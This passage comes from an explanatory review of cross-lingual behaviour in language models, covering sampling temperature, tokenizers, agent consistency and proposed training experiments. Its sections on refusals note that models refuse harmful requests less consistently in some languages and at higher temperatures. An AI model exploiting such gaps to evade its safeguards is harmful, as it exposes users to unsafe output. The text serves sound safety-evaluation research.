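| 1 | 95.9 | 93.8 | 92.8 | 87.5 | 74.5 | 74.7 |

(The paper's text gives somewhat lower figures for temperature 1, but the pattern is the same.)

Here temperature clearly affects some languages more than others. Raising it from 0 to 1 lowered the score by less than 2 points in Arabic and by more than 20 in Japanese and Chinese. The model therefore appears to handle Arabic and Japanese about equally well at temperature 0, but shows a large gap between them at temperature 1. The Japanese figures come from about 100 prompts, enough to establish a fall of that size. The experiment does not show why scores fell most in Japanese and Chinese, but tokenization, their share of the training data and the model's fine-tuning could all have contributed.

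The researchers examined 15 Chinese answers and found nine points at which the model switched to English. At those points, top-p had left an average of 3.6 tokens to choose from, compared with 1.6 elsewhere. The model's probability was spread over more tokens there, and sampling happened to pick an English word.

But sampling can't explain the worst failures in the study. At a temperature of 0.3, the chat version of Llama 2 answered none of the Korean prompts in Korean, while the version without instruction training always answered in Korean. The likely cause is fine-tuning on mostly English examples. When Marchisio and colleagues fine-tuned an earlier version of Command R on English data alone, the share of answers entirely in the right language fell from about 86% to 78%. When 10% of the data was in other languages, the share rose to 98%.

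Greedy decoding prevents slips into the wrong language only if the model's most likely token is in the right one. *Language Confusion Gate* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, checked this in Qwen3-8B as it translated English sentences into languages such as Arabic, Hebrew and Thai. At the points where a slip could occur, the most likely token was in the wrong language in 56.74% of cases, but a token in the right language was among the top three 99.29% of the time.

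Greedy decoding reduced the share of translations with stray Chinese or Japanese characters only from 4.5% to 4.2%. One might expect a larger drop, since greedy decoding should avoid the other 43% of slips. One possible reason is that it also makes some slips certain. If a wrong-language token has a probability of 60%, random sampling avoids it 40% of the time, but greedy decoding always chooses it.

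The results for Command R and Qwen3-8B are more consistent than they first appear. In Command R, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.3 prevented many slips into the wrong language, but lowering it from 0.3 to 0 made little difference. A high temperature can cause language confusion, but lowering it doesn't prevent slips where training has made a wrong-language token the most likely one.

*Language Confusion Gate* traces part of that preference to how the model calculates its scores. Each token has a list of numbers, its output vector, and the score of a token depends on both the direction and the length of that vector:

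$$z_i=\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert e_i\rVert\cos(h,e_i)$$

Here $h$ is the model's internal state and $e_i$ is the token's vector. A token with a long vector can get a high score even if its direction fits only moderately well. In Qwen3-8B, 10.7% of the Chinese and Japanese tokens were among the 5% with the longest vectors, compared with 0.14% of tokens in the scripts that the researchers class as low-resource. This difference gives Chinese an advantage over Hebrew at every temperature. The researchers add that vector length can't explain all slips, such as those between English and Chinese, which both have many long vectors.

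They also trained a small add-on program that predicts which scripts are acceptable at each step and blocks the others. It cut the share of Qwen3-8B's translations containing Chinese or Japanese characters to 0.1%. The commercial models they tested in 2025 used the wrong script less often than Qwen3-8B did without the add-on. Stray Latin letters appeared in 0.67% of GPT-5 Chat's translations and 0.35% of Claude Sonnet 4's.

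### Are predictions more concentrated in some languages?

Temperature has little effect when a model is almost certain of the next token. If a model's predictions are generally more concentrated in Polish than in English, the same temperature will produce less varied text in Polish. *The Randomness Floor* (Hryszko, 2026) reports such differences and argues that the tokenizer does not cause them.

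The measure compares the uncertainty of a prediction, $H$, with the most uncertainty that a vocabulary of $V$ tokens allows:

$$\text{concentration}=1-\frac{H}{\log V}$$

The score is 0 if every token is equally likely and 1 if the model is certain. Hryszko had the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 continue Wikipedia texts in five languages. The average scores were 0.329 in English, 0.388 in Japanese, 0.395 in Chinese, 0.401 in Polish and 0.408 in Arabic.

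The evidence against the tokenizer as a cause is weak. The rank correlation between concentration and tokens per character was only 0.10, but with five languages, the two rankings would have to match perfectly to pass the usual 5% threshold, so the test could have missed even a strong relationship. Characters are also a poor unit for comparing English with Chinese or Japanese. A test based on the number of different tokens the model used also has only five data points.

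Hryszko also argues that English and Polish share the same 104,969 tokens, because both use the Latin alphabet, yet differ in concentration. But that figure counts every Latin-script token in the vocabulary. A tokenizer can draw on the same list for both languages and still keep common English words whole while splitting Polish ones into fragments.

Such splitting could produce the reported difference by itself. Suppose a model has 8 bits of uncertainty about an English word and 8 bits about its Polish translation. If the English word is one token, its concentration on Qwen's vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens is 0.54. If the Polish word is four tokens, the average is 2 bits per token and the concentration is 0.88. Polish would look much more predictable even though the uncertainty per word is the same. The study adjusts for the estimated number of tokens in the prompt, but that does not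 correct for how the tokenizer splits the words the model writes.

The numbers are also hard to reconcile with readable text. An average of 0.329 means about 11.5 bits of uncertainty per token, as if the model were choosing among some 3,000 equally likely tokens at every step. One possible explanation is that the predictions were recorded incorrectly. The study therefore doesn't establish how much concentration differs between languages or whether the tokenizer is responsible.

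### Giving a model the same task twice

A model that takes different steps in English and Hindi might also take different steps when given the same English task twice. Mukherjee and colleagues measured both kinds of difference in **agents**, models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. They collected 2.38 million runs from eight models on parallel tasks in 41 languages.

The agents could search, calculate, translate into English, summarise or finish. The software recorded which tools they called and in what order, but it did not carry out the calls. To compare two lists of calls, $A$ and $B$, the researchers added up the lengths of the matching stretches, $M$, and calculated

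$$S=\frac{2M}{|A|+|B|}$$

If one run translates, searches and finishes, and another only searches and finishes, two calls match and the similarity is 4/5, or 0.8.

The researchers ran each task twice in each language, changing only the random seed. **Within-language agreement** is the average similarity between those two runs. **Cross-language agreement** compares the first run in one language with the second run in another. Because the seed differs in both comparisons, any extra disagreement between languages must come from the change of language. **Retention** is cross-language agreement divided by within-language agreement, or the share of a model's consistency that remains when the language changes.

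These are the averages for the four large models that reliably followed the required format:

| Temperature | Within languages | Across languages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.703 | 0.601 | 0.102 |
| 0 | 0.837 | 0.606 | 0.231 |

At temperature 0.5, repeat runs of the same model, differing only in the seed, had an agreement of only 0.70. Without these runs, a cross-language agreement of 0.60 would be easy to misread as evidence that changing the language changes 40% of a model's behaviour.

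Switching off random sampling made runs in the same language more alike but barely changed the agreement between runs in different languages. Sampling had therefore hidden part of the difference between languages rather than caused it. Some of the widening gap between same-language and cross-language agreement is automatic, because two runs in one language become nearly identical without randomness. The lack of a similar rise in agreement across languages is therefore more informative.

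Average agreement between languages can stay the same across sampling settings even when agreement on individual tasks changes a lot. Suppose each task has two possible routes, and at an ordinary temperature the model takes its preferred route 80% of the time. In half the tasks it prefers the same route in English and Hindi, and in the other half it prefers opposite routes. With sampling, the two languages agree 68% of the time in the first half and 32% in the second, for an average of 50%. With greedy decoding, the model always takes its preferred route, so agreement is 100% in the first half and 0% in the second, and the average is still 50%. Agreement between repeated runs in the same language rises from 68% to 100%.

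Mukherjee and colleagues also tried intermediate temperatures and concluded that cross-language differences do not depend on temperature. This fits their results well for Google's Gemma 3, the only model they tested at five temperatures from 0 to 1, where cross-language agreement stayed between 0.655 and 0.664. It fits only approximately for Sarvam-M, which they tested at four temperatures. That model's cross-language agreement fell from 0.623 at temperature 0 to 0.570 at 0.7, and its within-language agreement fell much further, from 0.880 to 0.598.

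**Rankings that reverse.** Temperature matters a great deal when researchers use the difference to rank models. The table shows the difference between within-language and cross-language agreement, adjusted for the number of calls, along with retention:

| Model | Difference at 0.5 | Difference at 0 | Retention at 0.5 | Retention at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 0.110 | 0.152 | 78.6% | 73.3% |
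| Gemma 3 27B | 0.107 | 0.213 | 83.1% | 72.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.092 | 0.243 | 85.5% | 70.9% |
| Sarvam-M | 0.035 | 0.222 | 92.2% | 70.8% |

At temperature 0.5, Sarvam-M seems the least affected by language and Qwen the most. With greedy decoding, Qwen has the smallest difference between languages and Sarvam-M the second largest. The rank correlation between the two rankings is −0.80. Sarvam-M seemed little affected at 0.5 because its runs already varied so much within each language that changing the language could not make them much less consistent.

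Retention takes this into account, and with greedy decoding all four models retained 71 to 73%. Mukherjee and colleagues present this as a striking regularity among large models. (Two smaller models with usable results retained 63% and 80%.)

The figure is less impressive than it sounds, because lists drawn from only five tools often match by accident. When the researchers compared lists from unrelated tasks, the average similarity was already about 0.56. Subtracting this from both sides of the ratio gives

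$$\frac{0.606-0.56}{0.837-0.56}\approx 0.17$$

In the paper's more detailed calculation, the models retained only 15 to 18% of the agreement beyond chance. Correcting for chance also makes the four models look less alike in relative terms, because a three-point spread is a larger fraction of about 16% than of about 72%. Instructions to use fewer or more tools changed uncorrected retention by 6 to 7 points, which is more than the spread between the four models.

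The agents often began non-English tasks by translating them into English. Qwen did so in 84% of cases and Sarvam-M in 43%. When the researchers required the agents to translate first, agreement across languages rose on five of six sets of tasks in Gemma and Sarvam-M, the two models that had translated least often. It rose on only three sets in Llama and two in Qwen. Inconsistent translation may therefore explain some of the differences between languages in some models. The test itself may have encouraged translation, since its instructions were in English and required tool use, and one of the tools translated text into English.

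### A parsing error and the limits of greedy decoding

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B initially had a measured accuracy of 1.7%, and the software could not find a list of calls in 76.4% of the model's runs. The model had often written sentences such as "We will use Translate" instead of using the exact format the software required. After the researchers added two worked examples to the prompt, measured accuracy rose to 44%. Among answers that the software could read, accuracy was 81% before and 76% after, so the examples had mostly taught the model the format.

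The same error made the model look unusually consistent on some tasks. Two empty lists are identical, so the software gave each such pair a perfect similarity score. If formatting failures are more common in one language than another, this kind of error can create a false gap in accuracy or hide a real difference in behaviour. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore removed pairs with an empty list and reported the failures separately.

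Some failures did vary by language. On the planning tasks, Qwen3-235B produced no readable list in about a fifth of runs. These failures were concentrated in low-resource Indian languages, and the same tasks failed in both runs.

The repeat runs also show that greedy decoding is not fully repeatable, since within-language agreement at temperature 0 was 0.837 rather than 1. The random seed did not cause the differences between runs, because greedy decoding does not use it. Gemma's agreement was nearly the same between two runs with the same seed (0.905) as between runs with different seeds (0.906).

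The researchers attribute the variation to servers processing requests in batches. The make-up of a batch can change tiny rounding errors in the model's calculations. When two tokens are almost equally likely, such an error can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different word. Qwen3-235B was by far the least repeatable, with a within-language agreement of 0.679. Its design, which sends each token through only some parts of the network, probably doesn't explain the low score on its own, because Llama 4 Maverick has a similar design and scored 0.901.

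Outputs varied more between greedy runs on tasks with longer lists of calls. Languages that need more tokens might be less repeatable for the same reason, since small errors have more chances to change the output, but the study did not test this. Researchers who use temperature 0 still need at least two runs in each language to know how much difference to expect from the server alone.

### Decoding and repeated arguments

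In *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?*, Lai (2026) compared the effect of sampling settings with the size of a language gap more directly. Four commercial models debated 71 motions in English, Arabic, Spanish, French, Russian and Chinese. Each debate had eight turns, and every model played the same role in all six versions of a motion.

Another model broke each speech into separate arguments. A program then measured how similar each argument was to its closest match from earlier in the debate, on a scale where 1 means the same. The Chinese debates scored 0.047 higher than the English ones, so their arguments seemed to repeat earlier ones more often. Chinese was the only language that scored above English with all three similarity programs Lai tried.

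The debates ran at each provider's default settings. To see whether other settings could remove the gap, Lai had models write a single turn from a fixed debate history at temperatures of 0.2, 0.7 and 1, and at four values of top-p from 0.70 to 1. Changing the settings never moved the score by more than 0.02, while the difference between languages in the same tests was roughly 0.04 to 0.08.

This is fairly good evidence that the settings did not create the gap in DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3, the only debaters whose settings could be changed. The result may not hold for the other two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Testing a single turn also can't show whether small effects would build up over a whole debate, where each speech influences the next.

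Repeat runs supported the average gap but not the results for individual motions. In three runs of ten motions, the Chinese debates scored an average of 0.060, 0.043 and 0.054 higher than the English ones. The motion with the largest gap in the first run, 0.102, had gaps of only 0.020 and 0.024 in the next two. If a researcher ran each debate only once, the topics that appeared most affected would mostly be chance results.

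The similarity measure was a bigger problem than the sampling settings. When Lai translated 30 of the Chinese debates into English and scored them again, the gap fell from 0.047 to 0.009, so most of the gap apparently came from how the similarity program handles Chinese text. A fairer comparison, with English debates that had been translated into Chinese and back, left a gap of 0.014. Lai concludes that we can't tell from the experiment whether this gap comes from the tokenizer, the training data or something else.

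### Temperature and refusals

Whether a model refuses a request can also depend on random sampling. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) repeated harmful requests with different seeds and temperatures, and counted how many requests a model refused in some runs and answered in others. For one model, the share of requests with these mixed results rose from 5.1% to 23.6% as the temperature increased. By contrast, *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a test of how models respond to unsafe requests, found that decoding settings had little effect.

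These results are compatible, because decisions can flip in both directions and leave the overall refusal rate unchanged. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of refusing each request in one half of a set and a 10% chance of refusing each request in the other half. Its average refusal rate is 50% with both sampling and greedy decoding. But with sampling, about 41% of requests will get both a refusal and an answer within five runs, while with greedy decoding, ideally, none will.

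The flips do not always cancel out. If greedy decoding leads a model to refuse every harmful request in English, randomness can only lower its English refusal rate. In a language where the model refuses half of them, flips can go either way. Raising the temperature could then shrink the gap between the languages by making the model less safe in English, without making it any safer in the other language.

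Tokenization could also affect the result, since the first few tokens of an answer often determine whether it will be a refusal. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of starting a helpful answer and a 30% chance of starting each of two differently worded refusals. Greedy decoding gives the helpful answer if all three openings begin with different tokens, but it gives a refusal if the two refusals share a first token, because that token then has a 60% chance. A model that is equally likely to refuse in two languages could therefore refuse in one and answer in the other at temperature 0.

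No published study seems to have tested this by giving a model the same harmful and harmless requests in several languages at several temperatures. The experiments that varied both temperature and language measured stray words, tool use and repeated arguments. GPT-5.2's refusal gap between English and Swahili is too large to be due to chance, but that comparison used only greedy decoding. Nobody has measured the gap at the settings people normally use.

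## Experiments that would separate the causes

Most experiments so far have varied only one or two suspected causes of a language gap. Tokenizer studies did not extend to safety tuning, and most safety-tuning studies kept the tokenizer and pretraining fixed. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes pretraining coverage and safety-tuning coverage as distinct, untested mechanisms. To separate the causes, researchers would have to train models that vary each one while holding the others constant.

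### The full design

For English and Swahili, the design has three training factors, each in two versions:

| Factor | As usual | Made fair |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | One shared tokenizer, built mostly from English | Matched to each language, so translations take equal numbers of tokens |
| Pretraining text | Natural amounts, with far less Swahili | The same content in both languages |
| Safety examples | English only | Both languages |

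Combining two tokenizers, two pretraining datasets and two versions of safety tuning gives eight kinds of model. Because safety tuning comes after pretraining, researchers need to pretrain only four kinds of model, then fine-tune each in two ways.

Sampling is a fourth factor, and testing it requires no extra training. Each finished model can answer at temperature 0, temperature 0.7, temperature 1 with top-p 0.9, and temperature 1 without top-p. If a gap between languages appears at temperature 0 but not at temperature 1 without top-p, it probably comes from the sampling settings.

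The main outcome is how much more often a model gives a usable harmful answer in Swahili than in English. Researchers should count refusals of harmless requests and off-topic answers separately. They also need the rate of harmful answers in each language, because the difference can shrink when the model gives more harmful answers in English.

Everything else should stay the same, including the architecture, the training procedure, the English text, the test prompts and the judges. This isn't fully possible, because models with different tokenizers can't have both equal text and equal training steps, and extra Swahili either replaces some of the English or makes training longer. Giving the other models the same amount of extra French would make the amount of training equal, but the French may help or harm their Swahili.

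Parallel training text already exists for some languages. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) is a trillion-token collection of pretraining text translated into 36 languages. For safety examples, *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) uses XSafety, a set of 2,800 queries that professionals translated into nine other languages and proofread twice. XSafety does not include Swahili, but Neuwinger and colleagues' MSafeTemp does.

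The English-only models should get ordinary Swahili instructions in place of the Swahili safety examples, so that both groups have the same amount of Swahili fine-tuning. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that even harmless examples change a model's safety differently depending on their language. A third group with extra English safety examples would control for the number of safety examples.

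Three pretraining runs for each of the four conditions make 12 runs, and two fine-tuned models from each run make 24 models. If each model answers 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests in both languages, five times at each of four settings, they will produce 960,000 answers in total. Mukherjee and colleagues collected more than twice as many agent runs.

Asking one model the same question many times can't replace training with new seeds. It shows how much that model's answers vary, but not how much a second model trained in the same way would differ. Suppose researchers pretrain $r$ models for one condition, fine-tune each $s$ times and run the whole test $m$ times on each result. The variance of their average is

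$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{pretraining}}}{r}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{tuning}}}{rs}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{sampling}}}{rsm}$$

If the three standard deviations are 3, 2 and 1 percentage points, testing one model five times gives a standard error of 3.6 points, and testing it 100 times still gives 3.6. Testing three separately pretrained models five times each reduces the standard error to 2.1 points.

Researchers can save money by repeating only some conditions with different random seeds. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* estimates seed variation from repeats of five of its 54 tokenizers. Scores vary more between seeds in languages with little training text, so the repeats should include models trained on natural amounts of Swahili.

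*Alignment without Transfer* (von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu, 2026) reports a partial version of such an experiment, crossing tokenizers with language pairs. It uses 39 models, each with 1 billion parameters, to test whether a fairer tokenizer helps a model apply what it learns in one language to another. Each tokenizer had 64,000 entries and was built from text in 419, 20, 5 or 2 languages. Each language pair combined English with German, French, Arabic or Chinese.

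Models whose tokenizer vocabularies were built from fewer languages generally represented translations more similarly in their early layers. For English and German, a close match first appeared in layer 13 of 16 with the 419-language tokenizer and in layer 10 with the two-language one. But this similarity did not improve transfer between languages. Adding English to the training data made predictions in the partner language about 0.55% worse on average, and the differences between tokenizers were not statistically significant (p = 0.42). Adding English improved predictions most in French, but made them worse in Arabic and Chinese with every tokenizer.

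Von Rad and colleagues ran each combination only once, so they used the interaction between tokenizer and language pair to estimate chance variation. This is a standard shortcut, but it can't distinguish chance from a real effect, such as a tokenizer that helps French and harms Chinese.

Their experiment shows that the disadvantage of Arabic and Chinese is not a product of unfair vocabulary size. It does not establish their broader conclusion that the disadvantage is not merely a product of the tokenizer. Even the fairest of their tokenizers gives Arabic and English almost no tokens in common, and having separate tokens may itself be a barrier.

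The 39 models took about 7,300 processor-hours to train, or under 190 each, so a university could afford 12 runs of this size. The models are public, so another team could add the safety tuning they lack. But models this small may write Swahili too poorly for a useful test of harmful answers.

### Why removing one cause at a time can mislead

It might seem cheaper to start from an ordinary model and make one thing fair at a time. In an invented case, a model gives harmful answers 30 percentage points more often in Swahili than in English. Retraining it under fairer conditions gives these gaps:

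| What the researchers equalise | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 |
| Pretraining data | 25 |
| Safety coverage | 28 |
| Both | 5 |

A researcher who equalises the data first would attribute 5 points to data and 20 to safety coverage, whereas one who equalises safety coverage first would attribute 23 to data and 2 to safety coverage.

This pattern is quite plausible, because Swahili safety examples can't do much for a model with poor Swahili, and a model with good Swahili may still lack examples of what to decline. The two changes together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, which statisticians call an **interaction**. Its size is the joint effect minus the two separate ones, 25 − 5 − 2 = 18 points.

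The **Shapley value**, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a group's earnings among its members, averages each cause's contribution over all possible orders:

$$\text{data}=\frac{5+23}{2}=14\qquad\text{safety}=\frac{2+20}{2}=11$$

The two values add up to the 25 points that the changes removed. The remaining 5 points could come from the tokenizer, the translations or anything else the researchers did not change.

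Three causes can be arranged in six orders. Averaging a cause's effect over these orders gives a weight of one third to its effect when it comes first, one third to its effect when it comes last, and one sixth to its effect after each of the other causes alone. This calculation requires results for all eight combinations of the causes.

Because Shapley values are averages, they don't show how the two causes interact. Suppose that in another model, equal data alone cuts the gap from 30 points to 16, equal safety coverage alone cuts it to 19, and both together cut it to 5. The Shapley values are again 14 and 11, but a developer who can only add data would remove 14 points in this model and 5 in the first one.

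The Shapley value can even hide a change that does harm. Suppose equal data alone widens the gap from 30 to 36 points, because the model now understands harmful Swahili requests that it used to misinterpret. If the other results stay as in the table, data contributes −6 points when it is equalized first and 23 when it is equalized second. Its Shapley value is the average, 8.5, which makes equal data look helpful. Researchers should therefore publish the gap for every combination and treat the Shapley value as a summary.

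The same problem arises in real studies. Janeiro and colleagues replaced the tokenizer of their matched Spanish models before they matched the text, so the effect attributed to each change might have been different if they had matched the text first.

Interactions also take more runs to measure. The effect of the tokenizer is a difference between two averages, each over two pretraining conditions. Its interaction with the data is the difference between the tokenizer's effect on one dataset and its effect on the other. This uses all four conditions without averaging them, so the standard error is twice as large. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the tokenizer's effect would take four times as many pretraining runs. A few runs might reveal an interaction of 18 points, but probably not one of 3 points.

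### Comparing a model before and after tuning

Researchers who can't afford pretraining can test a base model and its tuned version in each language, then compare the changes in the rate of harmful answers:

$$(\text{tuned}_{sw}-\text{base}_{sw})-(\text{tuned}_{en}-\text{base}_{en})$$

Tuning doesn't change a model's tokenizer or pretraining, so they can't fully explain a gap that appears only after tuning. Shen and colleagues' supervised tuning widened the gap between high- and low-resource languages.

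Attributing all of the widening gap between languages to safety tuning assumes that pretraining doesn't affect how much a model learns from safety examples. If those examples are less effective in languages with little pretraining data, a before-and-after comparison includes this interaction in the effect of tuning and can't detect it separately.

Base models tend to continue a request instead of answering it, so many of their outputs will be neither harmful answers nor refusals. Released chat models have had general instruction training as well as safety tuning, so differences between a base model and its chat version could come from either. Adding a third version, with the instruction training but no safety examples, would solve much of both problems.

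### Replacing the tokenizer of a trained model

Engineers can swap the tokenizer of a finished model and retrain its list of numbers for each token. *Bolmo* (2025) describes one family of methods, in which the altered model learns to match the original's behaviour. The swap isolates the tokenizer's effect only if the model's other abilities stay the same, which is doubtful given the extra training.

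*Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) separates the effects of two of these causes, the tokenizer and the training data. The project gave a 1-billion-parameter Llama model a new tokenizer and more Arabic pretraining, and its accuracy on ACVA, a test of Arab culture, rose from 0.60 to 0.72. A second copy with the same Arabic pretraining but the old tokenizer reached 0.70, so the extra text explains most of the rise. On another cultural test, the extra text alone raised accuracy only from 0.23 to 0.24, and adding the new tokenizer raised it to 0.27.

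*Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) reports that a similar tokenizer swap for Estonian made little difference to accuracy but cut training time by 26%.

Refusals are harder to study by swapping tokenizers, because a swap can damage a model's ability to follow instructions. In *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface* (2026), a Llama model with 3 billion parameters kept much of its general knowledge after receiving Qwen 2's tokenizer. But it scored 30.6 on an instruction-following test, while models converted with two other methods scored 62.8 and 58.5. If such a model refused less often in Swahili, the cause could be this damage rather than the new tokenizer.

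Multiple-choice tests may miss this kind of damage. *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports two broken models that would have looked undamaged on such tests. A good control is a sham swap, in which a second copy of the model keeps its own tokenizer but has its token lists reset and goes through the same retraining.

Researchers can also split text differently without retraining the model, since most vocabularies allow several ways to divide a word. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) found that instruction-tuned models handle unfamiliar splits surprisingly well, but *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) found that this depends heavily on the language, the model and the task. Such tests measure how a model handles splits it did not see in training, so they can't show what it would have learned from training text split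 that way. Choosing better splits may not help much either. *LangMAP* (2026) selects splits to suit each language from an existing vocabulary, and only one of its nine differences in grammar accuracy was clearly distinguishable from zero.

### Writing the same language in another script

People often type Hindi or Telugu in Latin letters, so researchers can keep the language the same and change only the script. In *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o translate 453 health questions into Nepali and five Indian languages, in both native script and Latin letters. Five models then judged how urgent each question was. The models scored an average of 5.4 points lower when the questions were in Latin letters.

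If a model responds differently to the same Hindi text in Devanagari and in Latin letters, the difference between English and Hindi can't explain the gap. But switching to Latin letters changes the number of tokens, the ambiguity of the spelling and the amount of similar text in the training data. To attribute the gap to any one of these, a researcher has to assume that the other two don't matter.

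Khullar and colleagues took real messages sent to a maternal health service and had GPT-4o convert the ones in Latin letters to the native script. Qwen3's score rose from 70.5 to 78.0, close to the 78.2 it got on messages that people had written in the native script. This test is useful for closed models, although the conversion may also have fixed spelling mistakes. Another Qwen model changed its verdict between temperatures more often when the message was in Latin letters, so script and sampling settings can also interact.

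The effect of script differs between models even within one language, so the language alone does not determine it. In *VakyArth* (2026), a test of implied meaning, Qwen3-32B was 23 points more accurate in Malayalam's own script than in Latin letters, while Cohere's Command A was slightly less accurate in Malayalam script than in Latin letters.

Changing the script before pretraining avoids the problem of unfamiliar text. In *One Form to Transfer Them All*, Zhang, Jencks and colleagues (2026) trained models on eight languages, in either their usual scripts or Latin letters. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the largest models scored 79.7 with the usual scripts and 81.6 with Latin letters. A model pretrained on the usual scripts and fine-tuned on Latin letters scored 70.4. Changing the script only after pretraining can therefore make Latin letters look harmful, even though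 they help slightly when used from the start.

Most of the benefit of writing different languages in Latin letters probably comes from the tokens they then share. *One Script Instead of Hundreds?* (2026) found that models trained on a single language, which have no other language to share tokens with, did about 1% worse with Latin letters than with the native script.

### Copies of English

A **cloned language** removes differences in grammar. Researchers duplicate every token in an English vocabulary and use the duplicates for some of the training text. The word "cat" might be token 500 in one copy and token 50,500 in the other, and the model gets no explicit information linking the two. If something it learns in one copy doesn't transfer to the other, the cause must be the separate tokens or the amount of text in each copy.

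In *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, K, Wang and colleagues (2019) created an early version, Fake-English, by shifting every character's numeric code. They trained small BERT models on real or fake English together with Spanish, Hindi or Russian. They then fine-tuned the models in English on the same kind of sentence-pair test and tested them in the other language. Removing all shared word pieces lowered scores by only 0.5 to 1.4 points, while scrambling the word order lowered them by up to 16.5 points, in Hindi. K's team concluded that shared vocabulary matters very little.

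Shifting characters can also change how the tokenizer splits words with punctuation, such as "dry-cleaning". *Identifying Necessary Elements for BERT's Multilinguality* (2020) avoided this by shifting the token numbers instead, as later studies do.

**Facts that stay in one copy.** Newer results contradict the conclusion that vocabulary hardly matters. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, inserted 2,048 invented facts into pretraining text, such as what a made-up company sells. Each fact appeared up to 1,000 times in each language. They then estimated how much an appearance in language $B$ helped the model answer questions in language $A$:

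$$\text{accuracy}_A=\alpha+\beta_A N_A+\beta_B N_B\qquad\text{carry-over}=100\times\frac{\beta_B}{\beta_A}$$

Here $N_A$ and $N_B$ are the numbers of appearances. A carry-over of 100% means that reading a fact in the other language is as good as reading it in the language of the question. These are the results for models with 360 million parameters (small negative values are noise around zero):

| Training languages | Carry-over |
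|---|---|
| Two copies of English, separate tokens | −2.6% |
| Two copies, 20% of each token's numbers shared | 8.6% |
| Two copies, 50% shared | 82.7% |
| English and Arabic | 0.9% |
| English and Arabic, each Arabic word replaced by an English one | 12.6% |
| The same, with the dictionary shuffled | 3.0% |
| English and Arabic in Latin letters | −0.3% |

Separate tokens were enough to stop facts from crossing between two identical languages. A 7-billion-parameter model did no better, with a carry-over of −1.5%. Sharing letters did not help Arabic, because few Arabic words resemble English words with the same meaning. This is consistent with Zhang and Jencks's experiment, where Latin letters helped and most of the languages had a close relative in the mix.

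The table also shows that separate tokens are only part of the problem. Arabic reached only 12.6% even with nearly all its words mapped to English tokens, while copies of English with half their tokens shared reached 82.7%. Gaber and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining gap could come from an imperfect dictionary or real differences between the languages.

As with facts, the transfer of grammar between languages may depend on shared tokens. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026), a preference for rules based on sentence structure carried over between languages that shared tokens, but almost disappeared when they shared none, even when both languages were English.

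K's team tested a skill and Gaber's tested facts, which may explain part of the disagreement. But *False Friends Are Not Foes* (2025) used the same sentence-pair task as K's team with real languages, and models with no shared vocabulary did significantly worse in every language pair, so the 2019 finding doesn't seem to hold in general.

**Equal data can reduce sharing.** *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation* (Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) trained models on two copies of the same language and varied how much text each copy got. For each copy, it divided the number of tokens a single-language model would need to predict the text equally well by the number the two-copy model had used from that copy. With an even split, the ratio was 0.89, so each copy slightly hindered the other. With a 90/10 split, the ratio was 2.08 for the rarer copy, so a single-language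 model would have needed about twice as much of that text to do as well.

This complicates the full design, because equalising the data might both add Swahili text and reduce what Swahili gains from English. The evidence for real languages is weaker. When French made up 10% of the training data alongside English, its ratio was 1.05, or 1.27 if the two languages shared tokens. The advantage disappeared with longer training.

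Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, trained models on up to eight copies of English. In one comparison, a model with eight copies took five times as many training steps as a single-copy model to predict text equally well. Such a model can share what it learns across copies, since the slowdown disappeared when matching tokens started training with the same initial values. Training on translations between two copies taught the model to translate almost perfectly but did not make it learn either copy any better.

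Howe and Wingate also use the method to measure transfer between real languages. They compare a model trained on one language, a model trained on several languages with an ordinary tokenizer, and a model trained on those same languages with entirely separate tokens for each language. If the ordinary multilingual model does no better than the one with separate tokens, it is not applying what it learns in one language to the others. In their own small multilingual models, the result fell in between.

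If "matched per language" meant separate vocabularies for English and Swahili, the token counts would be fair, but the languages would no longer share tokens. The full design therefore needs a single vocabulary with fair token counts, and ideally a third version with separate tokens to measure the effect of sharing.

The cloned-language studies measured predictions, facts, grammar and language tasks, but not refusals. Refusals may transfer between languages more easily than facts, since English safety examples clearly help in many other languages. Researchers could test this by making a copy of English either 1% or half of the pretraining text, and giving safety examples in the original English alone or in both versions. They would then test the model's refusals with harmful and harmless requests written in the copy.

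If the second language were a clone of English with separate tokens, translation errors could not affect the result, and the same judge could read every answer after software converted the tokens back into ordinary English. Splitting the clone's text into shorter tokens would add the tokenizer as a third factor. *PreAlign* (2024) calls a clone the easiest setting for testing transfer, so a large gap between English and the clone would show that data and separate tokens are enough to produce such a gap. To apply the effect sizes to Swahili, researchers would have to assume that grammar, culture and word meaning don't interact with those effects.

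### Models with open data, and closed models

The developers of Apertus and Olmo have published their training data or the means to rebuild it. Anyone can count the bytes of Swahili in pretraining, correct that count for the byte premium, and count the Swahili examples in safety tuning. The counts are approximate because language-detection software makes mistakes, especially with rare languages and pages that mix languages. Researchers can also check whether the test prompts appear in the training data, since that overlap may make a model look safer in English than it is.

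Counting the pretraining text and safety examples in each language can reveal languages with plenty of pretraining text but no safety examples, or with little text but many examples. Comparing these languages doesn't prove which factor causes a difference in the model's behavior, because the languages also differ in script, translation quality and much else.

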